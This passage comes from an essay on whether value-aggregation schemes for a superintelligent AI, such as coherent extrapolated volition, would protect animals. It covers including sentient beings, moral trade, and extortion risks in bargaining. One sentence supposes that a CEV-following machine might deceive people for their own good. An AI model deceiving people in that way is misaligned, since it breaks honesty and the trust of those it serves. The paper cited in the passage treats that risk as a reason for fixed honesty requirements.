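A judge using that check can mistake moral progress for disaster. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000, for example, might have been horrified by interracial marriage. A judge who loved traditional farming might reject a future without livestock, and one who cared little about hens might approve a future in which people still farm them.

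The Barcelona researcher Adrià Moret thinks animals should be included from the start. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) compares CEV with a version that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the head of the company that builds the AI. Men might come to care equally about women after enough reflection, but hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to leave women out. Moret argues that the risk is greater for animals because people usually care less about other species than about other humans, and factory farming is evidence of what that can lead to.

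In Moret's alternative, a machine would extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, including digital minds. Future beings would be included as soon as they existed, and the beings already included would decide which new ones to create, knowing that the newcomers would get a say. Moret doesn't let the machine aim to satisfy everyone it expects to exist after it acts, because it could then create vast numbers of simple minds with easily satisfied wishes to outvote everyone else.

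Suppose people still wanted to fill other planets with wildlife. As soon as animals began to suffer there, the animals' own wishes would count against letting the suffering continue. Moret's conclusion that the machine would almost certainly prevent vast suffering is still too confident. The victims' wishes help only if the machine recognises that they can suffer and gives their wishes enough weight, and they may already have suffered by the time it responds.

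The weighting problem is serious because wild vertebrates alone outnumber people by about 100,000 to one. If every vertebrate had an equal say, humans would have about 0.001% of the total. If a species' say depended on its mental capacities, the designers would again have to choose moral weights, and small differences in those weights could decide the outcome.

It is also unclear what an improved version of an animal's wishes would be. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about infants. A six-month-old has no wish to grow into an ordinary adult, so extrapolating its present mind might produce something its parents would find alien. Moret admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but he replies that all sentient beings at least want good experiences and freedom from bad ones. That may be enough reason to oppose battery cages, even if it doesn't settle how animals would want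 people to govern a galaxy.

Others object to choosing a group at all. The online critique *CEV* asks why the process should include living humans but not animals, the dead, people who might have been born, or minds that want to maximise suffering. Moret can answer that sentience is a relevant dividing line, because only sentient beings can be harmed in a way that matters to them. But sentient beings can have cruel wishes, and his process would include sadists as well as their victims.

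Another approach is to limit what the machine may do, regardless of whose wishes it follows. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes fixed requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, while allowing many different values beyond these. A machine that followed CEV might deceive people if their improved wishes favoured well-meant deception, but these requirements would forbid it. The paper defends them as useful for achieving almost any goal. A ban on severe suffering can't be defended this way, because a civilisation can achieve most of its goals while keeping hens in cages. The ban needs a moral argument, which makes it harder to present as neutral.

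### Buying an end to farming

Arbital gives a reason to think that animals would do well even if coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) counted only human wishes. CEV need not be a majority vote, and a small group with very strong wishes could outweigh a large group with weak ones. Once a superintelligence could give people almost anything, few would gain much from hurting animals, so a minority strongly opposed to such harm might be enough to prevent it.

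The same could happen through ordinary bargaining. Forethought defines a "moral trade" as an exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world by its own standards. For instance, a person can pay to free a caged bird. The deal works because the buyer cares much more about the bird than the seller does. Forethought expects opportunities for similar trades to protect digital minds, even if most people care little about them.

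Farmed animals may be easier to protect this way, because the majority would lose little by switching to good substitutes. Suppose 95% of people eat meat, own 95 of a society's 100 units of wealth, and would switch to cultivated meat if paid 0.1% of their wealth, or 0.095 units. The other 5% own 5 units and would pay up to half of that, 2.5 units, to close the farms. That is about 26 times the minimum the meat-eaters would accept, so almost any price in between would satisfy both groups.

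Cultivated meat helps because the same resources can give meat-eaters their meat and the minority a future without slaughter. Advanced AI could also make deals easier by negotiating on everyone's behalf and enforcing contracts that people couldn't break. In one possible deal, total utilitarians might agree to take every galaxy except the Milky Way and leave that one to people who want an ordinary utopia.

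Trade can end less farming when some people value farming itself. Suppose a tenth of the meat-eaters do, and would give it up only for a payment equal to half their wealth. They own 9.5 units, so their price is 4.75, which is more than the minority can pay, and they would keep farming. The minority could still buy out the other meat-eaters for less than 0.1 units, which would end most of the farming that continues through indifference.

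The animals' defenders also need something to trade. If a few rulers controlled everything and none of them cared about animals, nobody would make an offer. Timing can matter too, since Forethought notes that people who already have all the ordinary comforts may want ever more resources for themselves. And a defender of rights may think that nobody should have to pay for an animal's freedom, just as enslaved people's right to freedom didn't depend on the compensation Britain paid their owners. Buying an animal's freedom could still be the best available result where the law doesn't protect it.

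### Threats

Once people learn that someone will give up resources to stop cruelty, they can profit by threatening it. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources, which she'll use for things he doesn't value. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to do good. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never been able to make the threat.

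Even a few threats that people carry out could make the future's total value negative. As with farms, 1% of resources would be enough if each unit did 100 times as much harm as a unit used elsewhere did good. If everyone gave in to threats instead, people who care about animals would steadily lose wealth to people who don't, and would have less left to buy out ordinary farms.

The rules of a negotiation can affect how much people gain from extortion. One proposal for combining different people's wishes starts from a lottery in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator. People then look for an agreement that they all prefer to the lottery. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a dangerous flaw in this starting point.

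Suppose 1% of people would genuinely like to create a hell for everyone else. Hell is worth −100 to the others, a good future is worth 1, and a future with nothing in it for them is worth 0. The lottery gives the 99% an expected value of:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would therefore rather hand over every resource, and get 0, than risk the lottery. The 1% could take the whole future in exchange for not building hell. If they threatened animals instead of people, only those who cared about animals would have to give up resources, but the bargaining would work the same way.

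A better starting point would forbid everyone to cause severe suffering, whether or not a deal was reached. The cruel minority could then ask for a share of resources, but not in exchange for refraining from causing such suffering. People who cared about animals wouldn't have to bargain for this protection, and could use their resources to improve lives above that minimum. A minimal protection would therefore also stop people from using threats against animals as leverage, but only if it were in place before bargaining began. Forethought doubts whether groups with very different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevents such threats, or keep it stable afterwards. Those who expected to gain from making threats would have a strong reason to refuse.
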